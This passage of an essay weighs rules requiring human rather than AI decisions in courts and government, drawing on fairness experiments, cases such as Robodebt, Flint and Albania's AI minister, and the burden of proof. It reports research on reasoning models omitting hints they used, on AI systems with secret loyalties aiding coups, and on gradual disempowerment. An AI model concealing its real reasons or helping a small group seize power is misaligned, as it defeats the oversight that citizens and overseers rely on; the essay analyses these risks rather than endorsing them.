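The score is equally well calibrated for both groups, but people in the first group who won't reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk label. Huq recognizes that common measures of error can't all be equal across groups at once, and says that replacing the machine with a less accurate human doesn't solve the problem. But somebody still has to decide which kind of equality matters most. That is a moral judgment, so by his own standard the machine should not make it.

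Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses the proposal in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He thinks governments should test and audit AI systems and use them where they outperform people. He suggests that people might eventually demand a right to a machine decision. He cites eBay's automated dispute-resolution system, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute.

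The comparison with eBay is a weak guide to criminal justice, since a dissatisfied customer can shop elsewhere. "Better" is also hard to define when the purposes of a decision conflict. A sentencing system might reduce reoffending by imprisoning more people for longer, and the auditors would have to decide whether that counts as an improvement.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) propose an individual right, modeled on due process, to challenge significant AI decisions, in addition to advance checks on whole systems. Versions of this right differ in how precisely the law sets out the procedure and in whether it also gives people substantive standards to invoke. A detailed procedure is easier to use, but without substantive standards, a person may lose again under the same bad criteria.

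Huq's warning about Catherines and Elizabeths also applies here, because the people best able to challenge a decision may not be the people with the best cases. But a right to contest lets a person correct a false record without waiting for the next audit. A later challenge is enough when someone has lost a refund, but it can't return the months a defendant has spent in prison, so a defendant needs the chance to contest a sentence before it begins.

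### What language models change

Huq wrote in 2020 about tools that used past data to predict a measurable outcome. A language model can read a defendant's statement, ask questions and write an opinion, which strengthens some of his premises and weakens others.

His case against requiring a human hearing has become stronger. A model could consider Taylor's explanation and request the document that clears her name. Hearing everyone this way would be cheap, so access would depend less on who can afford to appeal. The model would still have to distinguish true stories from false ones, and people might learn to manipulate it. A phrase that sways a widely used model could work in every court that relies on it, whereas knowing which arguments sway one judge helps a lawyer only in that judge's courtroom. A fluent conversation also doesn't show that the model understands the defendant, and that understanding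 matters to people who see a hearing as a form of respect.

His claim that designers supply a machine's reasons in advance has become weaker. The designers of a risk score choose what it predicts and which facts it uses, but the developers of a general-purpose language model don't decide how many years a previous burglary should add to a sentence. The court could give the model instructions, but part of the answer would still come from patterns the model learned in training, which nobody chose for this purpose.

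Much of the technical basis for excluding AI from moral judgments is gone. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges had been influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a model can decide a contested case with no measurable outcome to predict. It can't show whether the judges' sympathy was a mistake. Arguments for reserving such decisions for people now have to be moral ones, such as role reversal.

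Language models also make calibration harder to define. A court can compare predicted reoffending with actual reoffending, but no later event proves that five years was the right sentence.

A written opinion may not contain the reasons that produced the decision. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are more than a year old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a sentencing model with the same weakness could be influenced by a defendant's surname and write only about his criminal record.

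Human judges have this problem too. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn reported the original experiment, run with federal judges, in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between two defendants whose differences were legally irrelevant. A precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy, and never mentioned the defendants' characteristics.

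An appeals court can check whether an opinion's arguments support the sentence without knowing what caused the sentence, as it does with human judges. To detect bias, however, the court needs to know the cause, which is easier to investigate with an AI because the defense could run the same case hundreds of times with a different surname, or with an old conviction removed. If, according to the opinion, the conviction added two years, but removing it doesn't change the sentence, the stated reason is doubtful. It could still be true, because another fact may have been enough to produce the same sentence, so the defense would also have to vary facts in combination.

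The defense could test an AI judge by repeating a case hundreds of times, which is impossible with a human judge, but only if the court keeps the exact model and instructions and gives the defense access to them. A company that refuses to disclose its method, as the maker of COMPAS did, would still have to allow this testing, or the defendant would lose the main advantage of being judged by a machine.

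### How fair people think AI judges are

Chen and colleagues tested whether people consider AI judges less fair. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, chosen to resemble the US population. Each participant read one story about a man who unsuccessfully sought a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied in whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether the man had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision was reached. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

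A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The results were similar.

| Change in the story | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Effect on fairness rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

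The gap between human and AI was about 0.56 points for sentencing and 0.35 for the camera, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Hearings raised the ratings of algorithms as well as humans, even though John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

Chen and colleagues suggest that courts could offset the gap by giving AI judges better procedures. In their second experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together added about as many points as using an algorithm took away. But this compares an AI that offers both with a human who offers neither. Defendants in US criminal courts can already speak to the judge before sentencing, so adding a hearing would only bring the AI up to the existing standard.

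In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap in favor of human judges, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John accounted for 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2 percent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, because the researchers did not vary the beliefs. If the estimates are right, evidence that an AI is accurate might close part of the gap. About 30 percent remains unexplained and may reflect reasons the survey didn't cover, such as role reversal.

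Several members of the team returned to the question in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, people again rated AI decisions as less fair than human ones. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the AI's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. In a separate team's study of 264 participants, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), people also rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like human ones.

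### Perceived fairness and the right to decide

These ratings matter to legitimacy, the right to rule, for two reasons. First, people may be noticing something that actually makes a procedure fair, such as a chance to answer the evidence. Second, acceptance has practical value. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people who think an authority treated them fairly are more willing to accept its decisions and obey the law, though Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence on obedience.

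But people can be satisfied with a procedure that doesn't deserve it. In the 2026 experiments, a brief human review raised perceived fairness as much as a careful one. A reviewer's value for accuracy or answerability depends on how carefully they consider the case, so the ratings did not reflect the most important difference between the reviews. Green warned about this false reassurance, which Chen and colleagues call "human-washing".

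The participants were also reading about a stranger's case, and a defendant who discovers that the judge spent two minutes on a recommendation might be less forgiving. Huq, on the other hand, suspects that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" that a later generation won't share. If so, ratings of AI judges are weak evidence of their legitimacy, whether the ratings are low today or high in 20 years.

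An average can also hide the views of the people with the most reason to worry. If a court adopted a nominal human reviewer because most of the public was satisfied with one, it would discount the doubts of the Black liberals for whom the gap only partly closed. Their doubts don't prove that the procedure is unfair, but the court would have to answer them by showing what the reviewer actually does, rather than by citing the majority's approval.

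## Checking how a rule distributes power

A rule that requires a human can do badly on accuracy and fairness in individual decisions and still matter for how power is distributed. A government that needs thousands of people to carry out its orders gives each of them a chance to refuse, delay, leak or resign. Removing one clerk changes almost nothing, but removing nearly all of them could let a few people at the top do things they couldn't do before.

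### Officials who refuse

In September 1972, President Richard Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, handed Johnnie Walters, the commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and later gave it to congressional staff. Software might have been better than Walters's employees at finding tax cheats, but it would have processed the list unless someone had designed it not to.

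An order is usually more likely to leak when more people have to carry it out. Suppose an abusive order needs 100 officials, each with a 2 percent chance of leaking it. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 percent. That estimate is too high for real officials, who share bosses and fears and so don't act independently. If software lets three people do the same work, the chance under the same assumptions falls to about 6 percent.

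Refusing an order is a weaker check than leaking it, because a leader can look for someone more willing. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals didn't prevent the firing, but the outcry they caused forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

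When soldiers refuse orders, the outcome also depends heavily on how many refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese army replaced him and went ahead. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns were far more likely to succeed when members of the security forces switched sides. Some defectors may have switched because the regime was already losing, so the study doesn't show exactly how much their refusal achieved.

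Human officials can also fail as a check. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used software to estimate what welfare recipients had earned and to demand repayment of supposed overpayments. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year. At its height, the scheme started about 20,000 a week, and it raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan needed new legislation. In 2017, a frontline employee, Colleen Taylor, told her superiors that they were pursuing people who owed nothing, but they continued. Automation made the abuse larger by removing the staff who had checked each case, but many of those who remained knew enough to object and stayed quiet. Officials can check power only if they understand what they are doing, have some protection if they refuse, and have someone outside the agency to tell.

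### The argument about rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher asked what happens to political legitimacy when algorithms increasingly structure public decisions. He calls a system that works this way an "algocracy". Such a system can still involve people in its decisions, and it doesn't require machines to seize power. A tax authority is already partly algocratic if its software picks the audit targets and its inspectors only follow up.

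Danaher adapts an argument about rule by experts from another philosopher, David Estlund. It starts from the premise that good outcomes help make public decisions legitimate. If some people are better than others at finding those outcomes, giving them authority would seem to make decisions more legitimate. Danaher applies the same reasoning to algorithms, so that the better they get at finding good outcomes, the stronger the case for relying on them.

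But Danaher thinks that legitimacy also depends on procedure, including whether people can understand public decisions and take part in them. Some algorithms rely on factors too complex to explain in human language, so using them could improve outcomes while shutting citizens out. He thinks resisting these systems would be morally undesirable because it would give up the better outcomes, but he doubts that any accommodation would satisfactorily restore human control. He notes that when a system can't be interpreted, even the people overseeing it may be poorly equipped to second-guess it. This also makes officials' refusal a weaker check, because an official who can't tell why the software chose a target can't tell that the target is a political enemy.

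*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant sense. This reply is more convincing for an imaginary government made entirely of software than for a real agency, which does have obligations and can't get rid of a duty to explain itself by buying a system that nobody can explain.

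*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions mostly invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy behind it. Seth Lazar is an exception. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he distinguishes between what power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. A benefits system could pursue a good goal by a fair method and still be objectionable if the people who control it were never authorized to govern. Computational systems create new power over people and strengthen existing power, so those who use them need authorization. Lazar concludes that citizens as a group must be able to find out whether the power is being used properly. Explaining a refusal only to the person who was refused a benefit isn't enough, because she can't tell from it whether the agency is refusing everyone in opposition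 districts.

Danaher's and Lazar's arguments rest on philosophical premises about legitimacy, which experiments can't refute. But they also depend on the factual claim that the systems in question are too opaque for public scrutiny. Opacity varies from system to system, and better tools for explaining models would weaken that claim.

### Governments that need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader prediction about what happens when states stop depending on their citizens. States have relied on ordinary people for taxes, labor and military service, and the paper argues that this reliance has pushed governments to educate people, extend political rights and respond to their wishes. Citizens' influence is most visible in elections, but even dictators need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let the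 regime fall.

If AI does most jobs, a government can get its revenue from AI profits and its security from machines, so it would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to move in this direction without a conspiracy, because automation is cheaper, rival states are doing it, and software doesn't challenge its superiors out of personal conviction. In their milder scenario, people keep voting and public services improve, but the votes have less and less effect. In their worst scenario, citizens struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

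Their main historical comparison is with "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and so need less from taxpayers. The evidence on those states is mixed. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for money, though Norway still depends on them to staff its police and ministries.

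*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for sharing the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The later stages don't follow if progress stalls before machines can replace police officers or senior civil servants, or if voters notice the change and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues respond to the point about voters by arguing that economic, cultural and political power reinforce each other, so companies profiting from automation would also fund campaigns against limits on it.

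*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) considers a faster and more deliberate route. Anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, or at least not to interfere. Advanced AI could do those people's work, so a head of state or the leader of an AI company might no longer need them. Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders might deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, that developers might build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or that a small group might have sole access to the most capable systems. They recommend that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that access to powerful systems be shared more widely.

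| Step in the argument | Support for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need officials and soldiers to cooperate | Recorded refusals; Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison of campaigns | Evidence, though the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Governments respond less to citizens whose taxes they don't need | Studies of oil-rich states | Disputed evidence |
| Software lets an agency act against more people with fewer staff | Robodebt | Evidence for clerical work, conjecture for most police and military work |
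| Competition makes governments keep replacing people | Incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe | Conjecture about how strong the incentives will be |
| A small group uses obedient AI to take power | No known case | Conjecture |
| The loss of human influence becomes permanent | No known case | Conjecture |

The early steps are enough to support some limits. A legislature can worry about a minister who can run a tax agency with a staff of ten, even if it doesn't believe in permanent disempowerment. Justifying a slowdown of automation across all of government requires the later steps. Requiring a human signature may not help much in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, because they expect oversight boards and elections to continue but lose actual control. On their account, effective oversight requires a government to depend on people's cooperation.

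### When discretion defeats the law

Officials can also use their discretion against the law or against the people they serve. Until 1965, registrars in the American South gave Black citizens literacy tests before letting them vote, and decided who had passed. The Voting Rights Act suspended the tests in the worst areas and let the federal government send its own examiners. In 2015 a Kentucky county clerk, Kim Davis, stopped issuing marriage licenses because the Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Couples in her county had a legal right to a license, though her defenders called her refusal an act of conscience.

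In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) sees automation as a remedy for this kind of problem. A legislature that creates a national program has to rely on thousands of officials, some of whom will be careless, lazy, biased or corrupt. An algorithm pursues the goal its designers gave it and has no interests of its own. He cites a 2011 study of the 15 most active disability judges in one Social Security office. One granted benefits to fewer than 10 percent of applicants and another to more than 90 percent. If the judges' caseloads were at all similar, many claims depended on which judge happened to hear them, and no voter or legislator had asked for that variation.

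Coglianese also expects automation to improve legislation. An algorithm needs a mathematically stated goal, so agencies might press lawmakers to state their aims more precisely. This is possible, but legislators often write vague statutes because they can't agree on anything more specific. If the statutes stay vague, the algorithm's designers will have to choose the goal. A small team would then make a decision that used to be spread among many disability judges, whose strictness and leniency partly offset each other.

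He limits his claim to cases where the designers are accountable to the public and their goals fit the legislation. Davidson and colleagues worry about cases where those conditions fail. Robodebt was a smaller failure of this kind, in which the software consistently followed unlawful instructions. So the two sides largely agree that automation makes commands more effective. They disagree about how often the people giving the commands will deserve that much obedience, and whether courts, auditors and journalists would catch them when they don't.

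The answer probably differs between tasks. Paying a pension gives an official little power over anyone, provided the amount is right and the recipient can appeal. Choosing whom to investigate, counting votes and ordering the use of force all affect who governs and who is free to oppose the government. A rule meant to keep power in check should require more people for those tasks than for routine payments. If it requires the same number for both, it needs another justification.

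Developers could also try to build refusal into the software. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic asks them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If that worked, an automated agency might be harder to abuse than one staffed by clerks too frightened to refuse. But whoever controls the training can weaken this safeguard, and a government could choose a model without it. Copies of one model are also likely to respond to an order in much the same way, so a single misjudgment could lead the whole agency to carry out an unlawful order, with no colleague to object, or to refuse a lawful one and halt the service.

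### Harms beyond the person being judged

Huq treats system-wide harms as negative externalities, meaning harms to people other than the person being judged. He finds that they don't justify a general right to a human decision either.

Shared mistakes are one such harm. Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects 30 percent of qualified applicants, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same software with the same error rate, and it always gives an applicant the same result, all ten reject the same 30 percent of qualified applicants. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary decision becomes a serious moral problem at this scale because it shuts people out of a range of opportunities.

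The example supports Huq's conclusion, since the employers could solve the problem without a human recruiter by using different software. But using several suppliers does much less to prevent the abuse of government power, because a ministry could tell five different systems to target the same opponents.

An individual right also protects poorly against system-wide harms. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person can consent to a fully automated decision. Suppose 95 percent of a welfare agency's clients do so because the software is faster. The agency will then need only a few caseworkers, and everyone will lose the check that a large staff provided, including the 5 percent who insisted on a human. Each client made a reasonable choice, and none had a reason to consider the loss to the others. A rule meant to keep power dispersed therefore has to be a duty on the institution that individuals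 can't waive. Huq's argument that these harms don't establish a general right is compatible with that kind of duty.

### Who chose the rule, and who may lift it

Who made a rule affects how much deference it deserves, even when the rule disperses power. Elected legislators deliberately chose SB 947, California's ban on dismissing workers by software alone. They heard objections and can lose their seats over it. Employers who opposed the law could argue against it and can try to repeal it. They therefore have some obligation to obey it, whether or not it works well.

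The case for keeping an inherited rule is weaker, because nobody with authority has decided that a human should do the job instead of a machine. But the rule is still valid law, people may have planned around it, and the decision to change it belongs to the legislature, not the agency that applies it.

An executive waiver gets its legitimacy from the law that permits it. When Congress has authorized an agency to grant exceptions, the agency carries out Congress's choice by granting them, and an elected president is politically accountable for how the agency uses that power. Without that authorization, a waiver has little claim to legitimacy. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during a labor dispute. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the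 will of Congress.

Waivers are most worrying when the rule restrains the executive itself. A transport agency gains no power over anyone when it excuses a driverless truck from a rule about foot brakes, but an interior ministry gains power over people when it excuses its own surveillance system from a rule requiring an officer's approval. Somebody other than the ministry, preferably a legislature or a court, should decide whether to grant that waiver.

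Legislatures can misuse their authority too. A majority party could use a democratic vote to automate election administration under a minister's sole control, which might leave the next majority unable to win an election or reverse the change. A legislature's approval of a rule matters most when voters can still reverse that choice.

### Lead pipes in Flint

When Flint, Michigan, dropped its pipe-finding model under public pressure, residents' reasons for distrust went back several years. In 2014, while a state-appointed manager ran the city, it switched its water supply to the Flint River. The water corroded old pipes and carried lead into people's homes, while officials insisted for more than a year that it was safe. When the city began to replace the pipes, its records were too poor to show which houses had lead or other hazardous lines.

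Volunteer computer scientists, led by Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz, built the model, which estimated each house's risk from facts such as its age, its location and the results of earlier digs. In 2017 crews checked 8,833 homes and replaced hazardous pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70 percent. In 2018 a new contractor, the engineering firm AECOM, stopped using the model. By mid-December, crews had dug at 10,531 properties and found pipes to replace at 1,567, or about 15 percent. Alexis Madrigal reported these results in *The Atlantic* in January 2019.

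Residents had complained when crews dug up a neighbor's yard and passed over their own. Mayor Karen Weaver's administration wanted crews to go block by block so that nobody would feel left out. After what had happened, residents had little reason to trust an official who told them their house was probably fine. The hit rate also leaves out part of what residents wanted, because it counts a dig that found a safe copper pipe as a miss, even though the family in the house learned that they didn't have a lead line.

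Some of the fall in the hit rate was unavoidable. Crews had replaced about 11,000 pipes in total by 2025, when the replacement program was nearly finished. That means fewer than 4,800 hazardous pipes could have been left after the 6,228 replacements in 2017, so even a perfect model could not have achieved a hit rate above about 45 percent over 10,531 digs. The actual rate was only a third of that. Abandoning the model may have left as many as 3,200 families waiting longer with dangerous pipes, even though crews dug enough that year to reach them all.

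A group of local pastors, a Flint resident and two national organizations had sued over the water, and in 2019 a federal court approved a revised settlement that required the city to use the model's predictions again. BlueConduit, a company founded by the model's developers, says that the hit rate then returned to about 70 percent. Some residents wanted block-by-block digging, while others went to court for a method that would find the lead sooner. Weaver had the authority to choose between the two methods and voters could hold her to account, so her choice was legitimate, though it was probably bad for the city's health.

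Human selection was a weak check on power here, because a mayor who chooses where crews dig can favor her supporters' neighborhoods more easily than one who has to follow a published ranking. The residents' distrust was reasonable, but the city could have answered it by publishing the predictions, testing a random sample of the houses marked safe, and promising to dig everywhere eventually. Crews eventually inspected more than 28,000 properties, so the choice in 2018 mainly affected whose pipes were removed first.

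### A candidate in Wyoming and a minister in Albania

Laws on public office usually assume that the officeholder is a natural person. Most are inherited rules written to exclude foreigners, children or nonresidents. In 2024 Victor Miller, a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, tested one of them by filing to run for mayor on behalf of "VIC", a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology. He promised that the bot would make the decisions and he would carry them out. Miller said he got the idea after the city turned down an anonymous public records request that he believed the law allowed him to make. He thought software would have applied the law correctly, a view similar to Coglianese's.

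Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that a candidate had to be a qualified elector, and therefore a real person. Local officials listed Miller on the ballot as the candidate, under the name "Vic". OpenAI cut off public access to the bot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Miller lost the August primary with about 3 percent of the vote.

The rule kept the bot off the ballot, but it couldn't have stopped Miller, if elected mayor, from doing whatever the bot recommended. Even then, the rule would have left the city with a person to sue, prosecute or vote out. OpenAI's decision points to a more practical reason for the rule. From San Francisco, the company could switch off the candidate, and it could presumably have changed the candidate's policies by changing the model. If VIC had won and governed alone, nobody in Cheyenne could have been sure who was running the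 city.

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that Diella, a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, would become a minister and gradually take over decisions on public contracts. He promised that this would make the contracts free of corruption. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to be ministers, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. President Bajram Begaj's decree avoided the problem by making Rama legally responsible for creating and operating Diella, which has only the title of minister.

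Rama got the publicity of an AI minister without changing the constitution, which would have taken a two-thirds majority in parliament that his Socialist Party didn't have. This changed little legally, because a prime minister can use software and remains answerable for it, but it could move political power toward him. A human procurement minister can resign in protest or tell a prosecutor about pressure to favor a friend's company. If Diella did make the decisions, the people best placed to notice such pressure would be the technicians who ran it, who would work at an agency under Rama's government.

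In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had the director of that agency, AKSHI, and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations concerned the agency's own contracts rather than tampering with Diella, and an arrest isn't a conviction. But the suspects ran the agency that built Diella, which makes it hard to rely on the claim that software is incorruptible. Rama had also announced that Diella would have 83 "children", one assistant for each Socialist member of parliament, to keep track of debates and suggest responses. Members who relied on them would be getting advice from a government-controlled system on how to do their jobs, including how to question the government.

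## Deciding who must prove their case

When the earlier tests don't settle whether a rule is worth keeping, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive and how strong that side's evidence must be to win. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, and the standard is very high. In most civil cases the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

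Suppose a law requires a caseworker to decide every claim for disability benefits, and a company offers software that has done well in trials. If the burden of proof is on the company, caseworkers will keep deciding claims until it proves that the software is good enough. The software will take over if the burden is instead on the law's defenders and they can't prove that caseworkers add something.

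### Reasons to defer to an old rule

Chesterton argued that people build fences on purpose, so a reformer who sees no point in one has probably overlooked something. He would let the reformer remove it after finding out what it was for and showing that the purpose was bad, has become bad, or is no longer served by the fence.

Under Chesterton's rule, someone who wants to repeal the benefits law only has to find out why it names a caseworker, even if the reason is just that caseworkers did the job at the time. But if no records survive and nobody can discover the reason, a literal reading of the rule would keep the law in place forever. Once a diligent search has failed, the burden of proof should pass to the people who want to keep the law.

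Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, expected more of reformers. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he argued that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". On this view, an institution can contain more knowledge than anyone working in it could put into words, because generations of people have adjusted it whenever something went wrong. A reformer may know exactly why the founders set it up and still not know everything it does now. Burke therefore wanted reformers to proceed with great caution and keep the parts that work. He didn't oppose all change, and he had supported the American Revolution.

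Burke's argument is only as good as the experience behind the institution. An agency that has handled benefit claims for a century may have learned which officials to trust, what training they need and when claimants should get a second opinion. But it can't have learned whether caseworkers decide better than software, because until recently there was no software to compare them with. Officials also don't learn much from mistakes they never hear about. The sponsors' stated reasons for a new rule such as California's SB 947 would easily satisfy Chesterton, but the rule has no accumulated experience behind it.

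Chesterton and Burke both defer to old arrangements because they may do good that nobody has noticed. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias toward keeping what has value, even when something of plainly greater value could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of their own relation to it, as with a family home. He also suggested, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given.

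Cohen would require the replacement to be enough better to justify losing the original, but he didn't say how much better. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes his essay, describes the bias as not absolute. Harry noted in a 2007 Crooked Timber post, *The Truth in Conservatism*, that Cohen declined to say how far people should honor this truth when it conflicts with other truths.

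His argument also covers only things that have value. It might protect trial by jury, which many people prize as an institution, but it's harder to see what it protects in a benefits office. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead bases the bias on the suffering people feel when they lose things they are attached to, even things of fairly neutral value. On that account, caseworkers might have the strongest case for keeping the current procedure, since few claimants are attached to it.

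None of these arguments favors humans as such. Lenders have used credit scores for decades, so Burke's reasoning gives some support to keeping them if a legislator wants to bring back loan officers.

### How strongly people favor what they already have

Deference is harder to justify if people overrate existing arrangements merely because they exist. To test for this bias, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions. One was how to invest an inheritance, with four options that included municipal bonds. When the inheritance was in cash, 32 percent chose the bonds. When much of it was already in the bonds, 47 percent kept them there, and when much of it was in another investment, only 21 percent switched to the bonds. The groups were small, but most of the other questions produced the same pattern. Across all the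 questions, an option that half the students would have chosen when there was no existing arrangement was chosen by about 59 percent when it was the existing arrangement.

In another question, on public policy, students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. They all received the same demand figures, but the previous commissioner's allocation to the town in an earlier drought varied.

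| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Students' average allocation (acre-feet) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

The students moved from the old policy toward the one the figures suggested, but stopped short of it. A legislator who inherits a rule requiring ten minutes of human review might similarly settle on eight or twelve minutes, when someone starting afresh would choose two or thirty.

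Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real decisions. In 1986, 43 percent of Harvard employees aged 42 to 51 who had joined a health plan before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 23 percent of recent joiners of the same age. Only about 3 percent of employees changed plans each year. Some of the long-standing members may have had a good reason to stay, such as keeping a trusted doctor. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with more than 600 Americans recruited online, found strong support for the bias in three of the four imaginary decisions it repeated.

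Keeping an existing arrangement can also be rational. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that the disadvantages of switching may outweigh the benefits, and that people who have forgotten why they made a choice can reasonably presume they had a good reason. That presumption resembles Chesterton's and gives little support to inherited rules.

Officials have another reason to leave rules alone. People tend to regret harm that follows from a new action more than harm that follows from doing nothing. An official who repeals the caseworker requirement will get the blame if the software wrongly refuses someone who then dies, but one who keeps it is unlikely to get the blame for similar refusals by caseworkers, even if caseworkers make more of them. This doesn't prove that repeal is right. Its supporters may be biased toward anything new, and accusations of bias can't settle which side has judged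 the rule correctly.

### Testing the amount of human review

A more useful challenge is to consider a change in the opposite direction, as Bostrom and Ord argued in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They were writing about medically safe ways of making people more intelligent. Many critics expected these to do more harm than good, but few would have wanted to make people less intelligent either. Bostrom and Ord replied that anyone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level is the best. If they can't, they may simply be favoring the status quo.

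The burden of proof shifts because most possible amounts of human review are not the best one. If we plot overall benefit against the amount of review, the curve may have one peak or a few, but at nearly every point a small change in one direction would improve things. Legislators who weren't looking for a peak would have reached one only by coincidence.

Human review can vary in the share of cases a person checks, the time spent on each, and the number of people who must agree. Suppose an agency's caseworkers check the 20 percent of claims to which its software gives the lowest confidence scores. The staff union says that checking fewer would miss too many errors, and the agency says that checking more would cause delays. Even if both are right, they haven't explained why 20 percent is best.

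An agency could have a good reason to check 20 percent of claims. Suppose a check costs $50 and a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm. A check is then worthwhile if it has more than a 5 percent chance of preventing an error, after allowing for the errors that caseworkers introduce. If the agency checks the most doubtful claims first and that chance falls to 5 percent after about 20 percent of claims, stopping there gives the greatest net benefit. An agency that chose 20 percent because it had enough staff to check that many does not have this justification.

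The challenge applies only to people who defend roughly today's amount of review. EPIC wants stronger protections than current law provides, and a company that wants no review isn't defending the present amount, so both would need other arguments. Bostrom and Ord say their test is less conclusive about very large changes, since a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. The test is therefore better for questioning ten minutes of review than for justifying none. It also considers only consequences, so it can't be used to answer someone who believes that only a fellow citizen should send a person to prison. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof.

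### When circumstances move the status quo

Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, for people who say any change would be too costly or risky. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a safe, permanent treatment can raise intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. But the outcome is the same as giving people the treatment without the poison, so there is a strong case that the treatment would have been good all along.

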